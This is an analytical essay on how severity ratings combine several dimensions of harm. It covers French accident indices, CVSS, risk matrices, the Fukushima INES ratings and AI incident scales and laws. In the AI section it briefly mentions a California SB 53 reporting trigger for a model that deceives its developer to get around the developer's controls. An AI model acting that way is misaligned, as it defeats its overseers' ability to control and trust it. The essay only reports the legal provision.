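France reports four indices for an industrial accident. If 0 stands for no recorded effect, each index runs from 0 to 6, so there are 7⁴ = 2,401 possible profiles. No index reaches 6 in 6⁴ = 1,296 of them. The highest-criterion rule gives the other 1,105 (46%) the same level, 6.

| Highest level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible profiles | 1 | 15 | 65 | 175 | 369 | 671 | 1,105 |

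If all profiles were equally likely, identifying one would take about 11 yes-or-no questions. Someone who already knew the highest level would still need about nine.

An average of the four indices has 25 possible values, and up to 231 profiles share the same value. For example, (3, 3, 3, 3) and (6, 6, 0, 0) both average 3, though hardly anyone would call them equally severe. Leximin, which compares the highest levels first and then the next highest, sorts the profiles into 210 groups, but separating more profiles does not necessarily make a rule better.

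Adding dimensions makes the highest level less informative. With ten indices, 79% of possible profiles would have a 6 on at least one index, and with all 18 parameters of the European scale, about 94% of profiles would have at least one 6.

These figures count possible profiles, not accidents. They don't mean that 46% of accidents reach level 6, because small accidents are presumably far more common than disasters. Harms also tend to occur together, so some profiles may never occur.

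### Turning a vector into a word

The eight inputs of CVSS version 3 can be combined in 2,592 ways, called vectors. The equations turn each vector into a score from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1, which allows at most 101 different scores. Not all of these occur, since the lowest score above zero is 1.6. The scores are then grouped into five ratings: None, Low, Medium, High and Critical. The 96 vectors with no impact are rated None, which leaves an average of 624 vectors for each of the other four ratings.

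The number of possible vectors overstates how much information users lose in practice, because the 66 vectors in the NIST test cover 90% of real flaws. But the scores of real flaws are close together. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), the middle half of the version 3 scores for 125 flaws fall between 6.5 and 8.8.

Bunching matters most to people deciding what to repair first. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) studied 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. They sorted the CVSS scores into ten equal bins and found more than half of the flaws in the top three. Six flaws tied for the highest score, 9.8, and the cutoff for the top 20 fell within a group of 198 flaws with the same score. A security team that can repair only 20 flaws this week would have to choose among those 198 by some other means.

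### How far the highest level can be wrong

A summary can lose a lot of detail and still be useful. In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, Aitel (2019) accepts that a scoring system may emphasise some aspects of a flaw over others. But he argues, based on the 2018 critique from Carnegie Mellon, that there is no reason to think CVSS does this usefully.

Most people want a single number for an accident to reflect roughly how much harm it did in total. The highest-criterion rule preserves this information fairly well if each level means ten times as much harm as the one below and a given level is equally severe on every dimension. If we ignore the bands for now and let a harm have an exact level such as 4.3, a harm at level x amounts to 10^x units.

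```
M = the largest harm on any dimension
T = the total harm on all n dimensions

M ≤ T ≤ n × M
log10 M ≤ log10 T ≤ log10 M + log10 n
```

The total harm T includes the largest single harm M, so it is at least M. It is at most n times M, because none of the n harms exceeds M. The highest level is log10 M, and a single harm as bad as all of them together would have level log10 T. The highest level therefore understates the total by at most log10 n, which is about 0.6 of a level for four dimensions and one full level for ten.

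The error reaches this maximum only if all the harms are equal. In the table below, 0 means no harm:

| Profile | Total harm | Level of the total | Highest level | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 400,000 | 5.60 | 5 | 5.00 |
| (5, 4, 4, 4) | 130,000 | 5.11 | 5 | 4.25 |
| (5, 3, 3, 3) | 103,000 | 5.01 | 5 | 3.50 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 100,000 | 5.00 | 5 | 1.25 |

The average does much worse, and is almost four levels too low for the last accident.

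Banding makes the error larger. A published level 3 can stand for any harm from 1,000 units to just under 10,000. If an accident causes four harms of 9,900 units each, they total 39,600, which is level 4.6, but the published level is 3. With n dimensions, the published level can be too low by almost 1 + log10 n, or 1.6 levels for four dimensions and two for ten. For four dimensions, banding can cause almost one level of that error, while ignoring all but the highest level causes at most 0.6.

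The same reasoning shows when people can trust a comparison of two accidents rated on the same four dimensions. If both have the same published level, one may have done almost 40 times as much harm as the other. If they are one level apart, the lower-rated accident may still have done almost four times as much harm. For example, an accident with four harms of 9,900 units each is level 3, while an accident with a single harm of 10,000 is level 4. If they are two levels apart, the higher-rated accident has always done more harm, because an accident at level 2 can't total more than 4,000 units and one at level 4 has at least 10,000. A two-level difference is reliable for up to ten dimensions.

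These limits depend on assumptions that no scale meets exactly. The European thresholds for deaths, for example, rise in much smaller steps. If every dimension rose in threefold steps, four equal harms combined would be 1.3 levels above one of them, or two levels above it if the steps were doublings. Poor calibration between dimensions adds more error. Once a harm reaches the open-ended top band, there is no limit on the error.

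On INES, the total is unclear because nobody can add a near miss to harm that people actually suffered. Harms can also make each other worse. An explosion may fill a hospital with patients just as a spill cuts off its water, and together they do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Philosophers who deny that deaths and pollution can be converted into a common unit would also deny that there is a total for the severity level to understate.

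### Cox's analysis of risk matrices

A risk matrix also combines bands, but its ranking errors can be much larger. It is a table with the probability of a hazard on one axis and the severity of its consequences on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox examined the mathematics of these tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

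Cox assumed that the true risk is probability times consequence, both measured from 0 to 1. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out his argument, beginning with a table of two rows and two columns. Suppose the bands meet at 0.5 and hazards are spread evenly and independently over the table, so that each cell holds a quarter of them. The colours are certain to rank two hazards correctly only if one is red and the other green, which happens for one pair in eight. If both have the same colour, the user can only guess. If only one is yellow, the colours may rank them in the wrong order. For example, a hazard with a probability of 0.9 and a consequence of 0.1 has a risk of 0.09 and is yellow, while one with 0.4 for both has a risk of 0.16 and is green.

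Cox's figure for typical matrices, which Talbot quotes, is that they can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs.

Such errors become the norm if severe hazards are rare and mild ones common, which is plausible because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. For example, if probability and consequence always add up to 0.75, every green hazard has a risk of at least 0.125 and every yellow one has less. The table then ranks every pair of green and yellow hazards the wrong way round, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right.

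Cox then asked what a table must look like to avoid the worst mistakes. He set three conditions:

- Every red hazard has a higher risk than every green one.
- A small increase in probability and consequence never moves a hazard straight from green to red.
- Hazards of equal risk have the same colour, as far as possible. Cox applied this only to red and green, because lines of equal risk are curves and can't follow the straight edges of the cells.

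He proved that the left column and the bottom row must then be entirely green, and that the next column and row can't contain red. With three colours, this leaves only one way to colour a three-by-three table and only one for a four-by-four table. Under the same assumption of evenly spread hazards, the four-by-four table is guaranteed to rank about 22% of pairs correctly, which is better than Cox's typical matrix but still leaves most pairs in doubt.

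Many published matrices don't meet these conditions. According to JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, most of the papers in one review had matrices with inconsistent colours, where some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band, so their ratings depend on the size of each spill. That makes the first leak "medium" and the second "high", even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

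### Replies to Cox

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the problem on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. They took the frequencies mostly from Canadian blood donors and assigned the severities themselves, on a scale from 10 to 100,000. The more severe infections tended to be less frequent, with a correlation of −0.81, which is the kind of case Cox had warned about.

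The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but no infection rated "medium" was less risky than one rated "low". To produce such an error, the researchers had to invent four more hazards from a curve fitted to their data. Two of these were rated "medium" with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was rated "low". The study shows that these errors can occur with realistic numbers, but 12 infections are too few to show how often they do. The researchers advise people to keep using matrices, but not to rely on them alone to make decisions.

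They also summarise two earlier replies. Levine (2012) proposed logarithmic bands to reduce the range of risks that share a colour. This removes the most extreme cases, which occur because a linear band that starts at zero can include risks close to zero. If both axes have tenfold bands, each cell covers at most a hundredfold range. Ball and Watt (2013) argued that the problem goes beyond the arithmetic, because deciding where to spend money involves much more than probability and consequence.

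Talbot points out that Cox himself recommended caution rather than abandoning matrices. Krisper wants to replace them with calculations that use measured quantities and probability distributions. That would avoid the banding errors, but only where people have enough data to estimate the quantities. For public warnings, *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the matrix but bases it on probability forecasts, and adds a method for checking afterwards how good the warnings were.

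### What publishing the profile recovers

Publishing the profile reverses the loss from combining dimensions, as the published vector does for a CVSS score.

With four calibrated dimensions and tenfold levels, knowing only the highest level narrows the total harm to a fortyfold range, and knowing the whole profile narrows it to a tenfold range. The remaining uncertainty comes from the bands, and only the original measurements can remove it.

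For the invented solvent leak, the profile (2, 2, 5, 1) doesn't show how much water the 5 stands for, that raters calculated this volume, or that the fish kill scored only a 2. To show these facts, officials would have to publish the amount for each criterion, how they obtained it and how uncertain it is. They would also have to mark missing figures as unknown instead of 0.

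## Does the rule change what people argue about?

The aggregation rule determines which facts can change the published rating. A company that wants a milder rating, or a campaigner who wants a harsher one, gains only by disputing those facts.

### Where to press

Under the highest-criterion rule, someone who wants a lower level has to reduce the score of the highest-scoring dimension. The refinery explosion at Châteauneuf-lès-Martigues had the profile (3, 4, 0, 6), where the 4 is for six deaths and the 6 is for €380 million of damage. On the single index of 1994, the owner would have had no reason to argue about the deaths. The owner's best argument would have been that half of the €380 million was lost production, which would have lowered the index to 5.

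Arguing for a higher level is easier, because one successful argument on any dimension is enough. If two dimensions share the top level, the owner has to bring down both to lower the overall level. A level is also easier to dispute when the harm is close to a threshold. People might well argue over a release of 51,000 terabecquerels, which is just inside INES Level 7, but nobody could argue 5.4 million terabecquerels down to Level 6.

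A formula gives people many more things to argue about. The table applies the CVSS 3.1 equations to two flaws that anyone can easily attack over a network. One gives an attacker complete control, and the other leaks a little data.

| Single change to the inputs | Takeover flaw, 9.8 | Small data leak, 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: local instead of network | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| Attack complexity: high instead of low | 8.1 | 3.7 |
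| Privileges required: low instead of none | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| User interaction: required instead of none | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| Confidentiality loss: one grade lower | 9.4 | 0 |

A software maker that wants to keep the takeover flaw from being rated "Critical" needs only one of the first four changes. A merchant who must keep the data leak's score below 4.0 to meet the payment-card rule has fewer options. Calling the attack local gives a score of exactly 4.0, which still fails, so the merchant would do better to argue that the attack is complex.

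When France publishes four indices, an argument about cost can change only the economic one. People can still compete over which index makes the headline. The refinery's owner would prefer to talk about the 0 for the environment, and the families of the dead about the 4. Industry announces the index for dangerous materials first, which makes that index more likely to get the headline, though not necessarily on purpose. A company could also keep its economic index low by never supplying the costs. IMPEL has complained about missing figures, but their absence alone doesn't show that anyone withheld them deliberately.

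People may dispute a rating even when no one has applied pressure. Honest people can read the same criterion differently, in which case their errors should go in both directions. Facts may also be missing early in an accident, so the level should follow the evidence as it arrives. In strategic rating, the rater chooses a level because of its consequences, so the errors should favour the rater's interests and cluster on the convenient side of a threshold.

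### Fukushima, from Level 3 to Level 7

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami about 15 metres high cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant with six reactors on Japan's east coast. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 had been running and lost their cooling. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), gave each reactor its own provisional INES level. Naoto Sekimura chaired the committee that was to advise on the official level. Sekimura (2011), in *Overview of the Accident in Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants*, lists the area that governed each rating:

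| Date in 2011 | What NISA rated | Level | Governing area |
|---|---|---|---|
| About ten hours after the earthquake | Daiichi reactors 1, 2 and 3; reactors 1, 2 and 4 at the nearby Daini plant | 3 each | Defence in depth |
| 12 March, evening | Daiichi reactor 1 | 4 | Barriers and controls |
| 18 March | Daiichi reactors 1, 2 and 3 | 5 each | Barriers and controls |
| 18 March | Daiichi reactor 4 | 3 | Defence in depth |
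| 12 April | Daiichi | 7 | People and environment |

The highest rating possible is Level 3 under defence in depth and Level 5 under barriers and controls. After 18 March, worse findings about the fuel therefore could not have raised the rating, and only harm to people or an estimate of the release could have done so.

Laka Foundation's *Abnormal rise of radioactive dosage value at site boundary (INES Level 4)* reproduces the Level 5 report for reactor 1. According to the report, NISA had come to believe that more than a few per cent of the core's radioactive content had escaped from the fuel, but failed instruments prevented a detailed estimate. NISA could not yet rate the impact on people and the environment, so the published 5 meant "at least 5". A reader who saw only the number could not have known this.

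By then, foreign critics had already called the rating too low. The Los Angeles Times' *Radiation exposure* (2011) reported that on 15 March, when Japan's rating was still Level 4, the head of the French nuclear regulator, André-Claude Lacoste, said "It's clear we are at Level 6". Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fukushima après le séisme et le tsunami* gives his two reasons: damage to the containment of reactor 2 and a fire near the used fuel pool at reactor 4. Neither is a criterion for Level 6, which requires either a release above about 5,000 terabecquerels or more than 30 people with a probably fatal dose. But both were signs of a large release, and the French rating turned out to be closer to the final rating than Japan's was.

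ISIS, an American institute that studies nuclear weapons, objected to rating each reactor separately. It argued that radiation from several buildings is one hazard to the public, and kept its own assessment at Level 6 after Japan moved to Level 5. The objection is sound in principle. If three reactors each released 20,000 terabecquerels, each would be Level 6, but together they would be Level 7. So under a highest-criterion rule, people can also dispute what counts as one event.

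At Fukushima, though, the level had stayed at 5 because NISA had no estimate of the release, not because of the split. In April NISA estimated the total release at the equivalent of 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131. If that came from three reactors, at least one must have released more than 120,000, which is Level 7 by itself.

METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) explains the change of 12 April. NISA calculated the release from an analysis of the reactors' condition. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body, estimated a total of 630,000 from radiation measurements. The two results differ by a factor of 1.7, but both are far above the threshold of about 50,000. NISA's figure for iodine alone was 130,000, so nobody could have lowered the level by disputing how much caesium should count. According to NucNet's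 *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*, the new rating treated reactors 1, 2 and 3 as a single event. In its report to the IAEA, reproduced by the Laka Foundation, NISA acknowledged that it hadn't established how much each reactor had released.

After the accident was rated at the top level, Japanese officials and engineers cited facts that the level leaves out. METI put the release at about 10% of Chernobyl's. Sekimura noted in slides that 28 people died of acute radiation exposure at Chernobyl and none did at Fukushima.

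Some critics now suspected Japan of exaggerating the accident. Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, called the new rating "more of a financial issue, than a nuclear one" and guessed that it was linked to insurance, but gave no evidence, according to The Moscow Times' *Kiriyenko Japan Is Exaggerating Crisis* (2011). Energy Daily reported that Rosatom put the accident between Levels 5 and 6. Bøhmer, of the environmental group Bellona, replied that the Japanese figures were ten times the limit in the INES guidelines, which is roughly true of both Japanese estimates. To defend a lower level, Kiriyenko would have had to show that both estimates were several times too high.

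Others accused Japan of waiting too long. International Viewpoint's *Fukushima a level 7 accident*, an article on a left-wing political site, points out that the government announced Level 7 only after the local elections of 10 April. The timing is suggestive, but a two-day gap can't show that the government delayed the announcement on purpose. Showing that would require a release estimate that NISA already had before the vote.

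The evidence fits early uncertainty better than strategy. Each rise followed new information or a new analysis, and in mid-March the head of the IAEA said he didn't know whether the containment of reactor 2 had a crack, a hole or no damage. NISA may still have been slow to estimate the release, and a government ministry had obvious reasons not to hurry. The records don't rule out a deliberate delay, because they would be the same either way.

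The official level was to follow once investigators had confirmed the causes and the measures to prevent a repeat. *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, published by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, still describes the accident as "provisionally rated Level 7".

### Scoring the same flaw twice

At Fukushima the facts changed between ratings. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) measured how much people disagree when the facts stay the same and nothing depends on the score. They recruited 196 people who use CVSS and randomly split them into two groups. Each person used version 3.1 to score four flaws from written descriptions. The researchers concentrated on attack vector, user interaction and scope because experienced users had called these inputs difficult. They took the correct answers from similar cases in FIRST's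 published examples.

One flaw let an attacker take over a computer when its owner opened a malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat. About 60% of participants called the attack local, which is correct because the faulty program runs on the victim's machine. The other 40% called it a network attack, and some pointed out that the PDF arrives over the internet. If all three losses are High and the other inputs are at their worst, except that a user must open the file, the score is 7.8 for a local attack and 8.8 for a network attack.

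Participants agreed even less about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script on a website and the script runs in every visitor's browser. FIRST counts visiting the page as user interaction, but only 58% of the participants did. Their answers scored 0.02 on the study's measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect. They also split about 60 to 40 on scope, as they did for all five flaws where the researchers examined it. For a scripting flaw that needs no privileges and causes two Low losses, changing the user interaction and scope ratings can raise the score from 5.4 to 7.2, or from "Medium" to "High".

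Experience made no measurable difference. People who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. All the personal factors in the study together explained only 12% of the variation in how many answers people got right.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their flaws, mixed with two that were new to them. Forty of the 59 (68%) put at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band, 24 down and 27 up. This near-even split would be expected if people were being inconsistent rather than deliberately pushing scores in one direction.

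The 68% probably overstates the problem for ordinary flaws. Two of the four repeated items had produced especially inconsistent answers in the first survey. The other two were weaknesses that do no damage by themselves, such as a server that reveals which software version it runs. Some participants doubted that CVSS should cover them.

One participant admitted to working backwards from a "Low" score for such a weakness, "arbitrarily" choosing physical contact as the attack vector. The same change lowers the score of the small data leak in the table above from 5.3 to 2.4. The participant apparently wanted the score to match an honest opinion, but someone who wanted to please an employer could do the same.

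The survey couldn't detect strategic rating, because nobody stood to gain from a score. But it shows how easily such rating could go unnoticed. If 40% of honest users would choose the more convenient answer anyway, a single score doesn't show why the rater chose it.

### A flaw that fell from 9.1 to 3.4

Raters' errors become harmful once other people act on the score. In December 2024 the developers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, announced a flaw, CVE-2024-11053, which they rated low because an attack would work only in special circumstances. They rate severity with one of four words and refuse to use CVSS because, they say, no single score can suit a program with more than 20 billion installations.

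The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds missing scores to the public catalogue of flaws, gave this one 9.1, or "Critical". It entered the score on 11 December, according to curl, and security websites soon reported a critical flaw. In *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, says he publicly asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3. Less than 90 minutes later, CISA changed it to 3.4 without giving a reason or mentioning his request. The researcher who found the flaw also called the 9.1 wrong, although finders usually benefit from a high score.

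Small changes in wording can produce such jumps. An easy network attack scores 9.1 if it causes High losses of both confidentiality and integrity, and 5.3 if its only effect is a Low loss of confidentiality. With that same Low loss, the score is 3.4 if the attack is complex, needs a user's help and crosses a security boundary.

The payment-card threshold of 4.0 lies between the last two scores, so a merchant with this flaw would still have failed under Stenberg's proposed score but would pass under CISA's final one. Stenberg also describes scanning programs that raise an alarm above a set score, and companies whose contracts require them to deal with such alarms within a fixed number of days. At the time, the curl project based its payments to people who reported flaws on its own severity level, so the finder had a financial reason to want a higher level and the project had one to want a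 lower level.

Stenberg blames haste and ignorance. He argues that CISA scores flaws in far too many products to have an expert on each, and that it faces no consequences for its mistakes because worried users write to the curl team instead. One reader objected that the curl team can't know how everyone uses its program, and that the same flaw may be critical for one user and irrelevant to another. That is a fair argument for publishing different scores for different uses, but it doesn't justify the 9.1, which CISA dropped almost at once. The score looks like an honest error, since CISA had nothing obvious to gain from setting it high.

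Stenberg had made a similar complaint about NVD in *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (2023). The only way to dispute an NVD score was through a free-text form. He later found that the company then submitting curl's records had caused some of them to reach the catalogue without a severity level, and he accepted that someone would naturally add the missing levels.

A vulnerability record does not have to include a score. But CISA treats a record without one as incomplete and may add a score without consulting the maintainer, as heise online's *Vulnerability assessment* explains. The curl team considered preventing this by entering invented scores, a well-intentioned form of strategic rating, but decided that doing so would be too close to lying.

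### Who scores flaws in 2026

Until April 2026, NVD staff aimed to score every flaw themselves, even if the organisation that registered it, often the software's maker, had already done so. NIST, which runs the database, announced that from 15 April it would no longer routinely add a second score, though users can request one by email (NIST, 2026). The number of registered flaws had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Staff now analyse the flaws that meet NIST's priority criteria first, and have marked the backlog of older ones "Not Scheduled".

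The change saves duplicate work, but the maker's score will more often be the only one. That removes some of the best evidence about strategic rating. To find out whether makers rate strategically, researchers could compare their scores with independent scores for the same flaws, and check whether the makers' scores cluster just below a cut-off, at 3.9 or 8.9. Counting the scores below a cut-off wouldn't be enough, because the equations produce some values more often than others. Neither the survey nor the curl dispute includes such a comparison, so neither shows how common strategic rating is.

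### Remedies

Independent raters have less reason to bias a result, but they may also know less. At Fukushima, the French regulator's rating in mid-March was closer to the eventual Level 7 than NISA's, and the Nuclear Safety Commission's separate calculation confirmed that level. In the curl case, though, the outside rater made the mistake.

Adding raters doesn't help if most of them misunderstand the criterion. For the scripting flaws in the survey, the correct answer was that scope had changed, and only about 40% of participants chose it. At that rate, a randomly chosen rater would be right about 40% of the time, but a majority vote of five would be right only about 32% of the time. It is better to rewrite or drop the criterion, and CVSS 4.0 has dropped scope.

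Published reasons help people find errors and argue about the right thing. CISA keeps its data in a public repository, so Stenberg could see the score and propose another. However, CISA said nothing about the correction, so others could not learn from it. The reasons also have to reach the people who use the score. A developer of scanning software commented on Stenberg's post that curl's own "low" label seemed to disappear before it reached the central catalogue, so his program had little but the CVSS score. For INES, a one-sentence explanation would have been enough on 18 March: "at least Level 5 because of fuel damage; release not yet estimated".

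Provisional ratings are the right response to missing facts, but under the highest-criterion rule they tend to rise as raters add areas. Even honest officials will then seem to have played the accident down at first. The rise can also make it look as if the accident is getting worse. Merrifield (2011), in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*, writes that the Level 7 announcement heightened international concern. AESJ, Japan's society of nuclear engineers, had to explain in *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* that conditions at the plant had not changed and that radiation around it was gradually falling. CVSS scores can rise or fall, but Stenberg expects some websites to keep calling the curl flaw critical long after the correction.

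Removing penalties takes away one motive for skewing a rating, but the rating can still matter to a government or a company. INES carries no fine, yet people still suspected that elections or insurance had influenced the Fukushima levels. The payment-card rule is easier to improve, because attaching a duty to one number was a choice. For scores close to 4.0, assessors could check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on the merchant's own system. That would take more work than reading a score, and it would give merchants a reason to dispute the assessor's findings.

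## How are harms from AI combined today?

An AI system can leak people's data, discriminate against them, or give advice that gets someone killed. A scale for AI incidents therefore has to cover more kinds of harm than the European scale of industrial accidents. The rules in use or proposed for AI mostly resemble those for reactors, chemical plants and software flaws, and have similar problems.

### A tracker that keeps the dimensions apart

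The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read these reports and rate each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), separately for each kind of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* counts 1,600 incidents.

The scale began with ten categories, adapted from a framework by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They are physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker's developers then added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse, so the current version has 13.

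Each incident thus gets 13 levels and no official overall level. Mylius (2025), who developed the tool, says in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that he does not claim levels are equivalent across categories. A 4 for privacy is severe compared with other privacy harms, but it may not be as bad as a 4 for physical harm. Because the levels are not calibrated across categories, there is no basis for ranking incidents by their highest level.

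MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident page offers such a ranking anyway. One preset search lists incidents caused by malicious actors "most severe first", sorted by a field called "highestSeverityScore". A large data breach can then tie with an attack that killed hundreds of people. An older page, *High Severity Multiple Categories*, picked out incidents with moderate or high levels in several categories at once, which is closer to a counting rule. That page reported that the number of such incidents almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

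A level of 1 is ambiguous too, because "negligible" includes incidents for which nobody reported any harm of that kind. The French indices have the same problem with missing figures.

The evidence that the language model rates incidents correctly is still thin. In 2025 Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful pilot. Two reviewers independently rated ten incidents in the original ten categories, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. The team measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and that penalises large differences more than small ones. The reviewers' kappa was 0.31, which statisticians usually call "fair" agreement.

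The reviewers then settled their differences, and the team compared eight language models' ratings with the agreed ones. Several models matched the agreed ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but the reviewers' agreement was low, at 0.31. The comparison may also favour the models, because ratings that two people have discussed probably contain fewer mistakes than one person's. Haiku 4.5 was among the three best models on severity, but this may be partly luck, because it repeated its own answers only 69% of the time on average across all the tracker's classifications. The pilot didn't cover the three new categories, and the team plans a larger study.

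### One level from the same scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also uses the ten-category scale, but adds a rule for combining harms. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in three rounds in late 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. According to MIT FutureTech, which published an interactive chart of the results, the experts were told to use the highest level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

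The survey therefore needs the equivalence between categories that Mylius declined to claim. These are the top three levels for four of the ten categories:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | systematic voter suppression | breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4, severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | authoritarian takeover | breach affecting more than 1 million people |
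| 5, catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | global democratic collapse | total surveillance state |

If "casualties" means deaths and Level 4 starts at 100 of them, the lowest figures at Levels 3 and 4 equate one death with $1 million, while those at Level 5 equate it with $100,000. Both amounts are far below the $7.4 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels might not match. For example, they suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They say that agreeing on a better scale would take a separate expert study.

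After trying the scale with six experts, they also raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. They left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

In the best-known result, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. The highest-criterion rule raises these figures because a risk can count as catastrophic in any of ten categories. If each category had an independent 1% chance of reaching Level 5, the chance that at least one would reach it would be 9.6%. The effect is smaller if catastrophes tend to occur together, as a war and an economic collapse might. The result also does not show whether an expert was thinking of a million deaths or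 a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

The survey also reports average levels, which treat every step between levels as equal. "Dangerous capabilities", such as an AI system's ability to help design weapons, and "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers, both average 3.49. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The financial thresholds rise roughly a hundredfold with each level. If severity rose at the same rate, dangerous capabilities would be clearly worse.

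### Two laws with alternative triggers

Laws need a yes-or-no answer to whether an incident counts. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads to any of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

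This is a highest-criterion rule with two outcomes, like the French test for a major industrial accident, so one death is enough.

The AI Act's definition contains no numbers. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies therefore cannot test parts of it. To apply the third criterion, a developer would have to list every relevant legal obligation, work out what infringes each one, and find signs of infringement in its own data.

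SB 53, the law California adopted in 2025 for the most capable AI models, sets two numerical thresholds. A single incident meets the first if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and the second if it does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per casualty, which is 20 times the survey's rate at Levels 3 and 4. The law adds deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet the first threshold. It doesn't combine casualties with property damage, so an incident that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither.

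Such an incident could still qualify under one of SB 53's other triggers. One is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but only if the theft leads to actual harm such as a death. Another applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no harm results. Gomez and colleagues, who assessed both laws as they stood in April 2026, consider this the only trigger in SB 53 that applies before anyone has suffered harm.

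An incident can meet a definition even if the company doesn't have to report it yet. The AI Act's duties, for example, start on different dates for different kinds of AI system.

### AI Harmonics and the average rank

The tracker rates incidents one at a time. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks whole categories of harm, to help regulators decide which to deal with first. Its data are 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection. Each annotation, made in March or April 2024, gives the kind of harm and the group that suffered it.

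The researchers put nine groups in order, from those whose harm they treat as least severe to those whose harm they treat as most severe: artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public. For each category of harm, they then calculate the share of annotations that concern each group. With M groups, and with f₁ as the share of the lowest group, f₂ as the share of the next and so on, the score is:

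```
Points on a graph:  (f1 + f2 + ... + fk,  k / M)   for k = 0, 1, ..., M

AIH = area under the line that joins the points
    = (average rank − 0.5) / M
```

The second expression follows from the first because each group adds a strip whose width is its share and whose average height is (rank − 0.5) / M. Suppose there are three groups, and 20% of the annotations concern the lowest, 30% the middle and 50% the highest. The average rank is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.3, so the score is (2.3 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.6.

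Vei and colleagues present AIH as a measure that needs only the order of the ranks and assumes nothing about the distances between them. But averaging ranks treats those distances as equal, just as averaging European severity levels does. Moving an annotation from artists to subjects raises the score by the same amount as moving one from government to the general public. The researchers themselves show that AIH is a rescaled version of the Criticality Index, an older measure of cyber risk that averages ranks.

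Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73 each. Autonomy scored 0.53 and financial harm 0.51. The researchers conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention.

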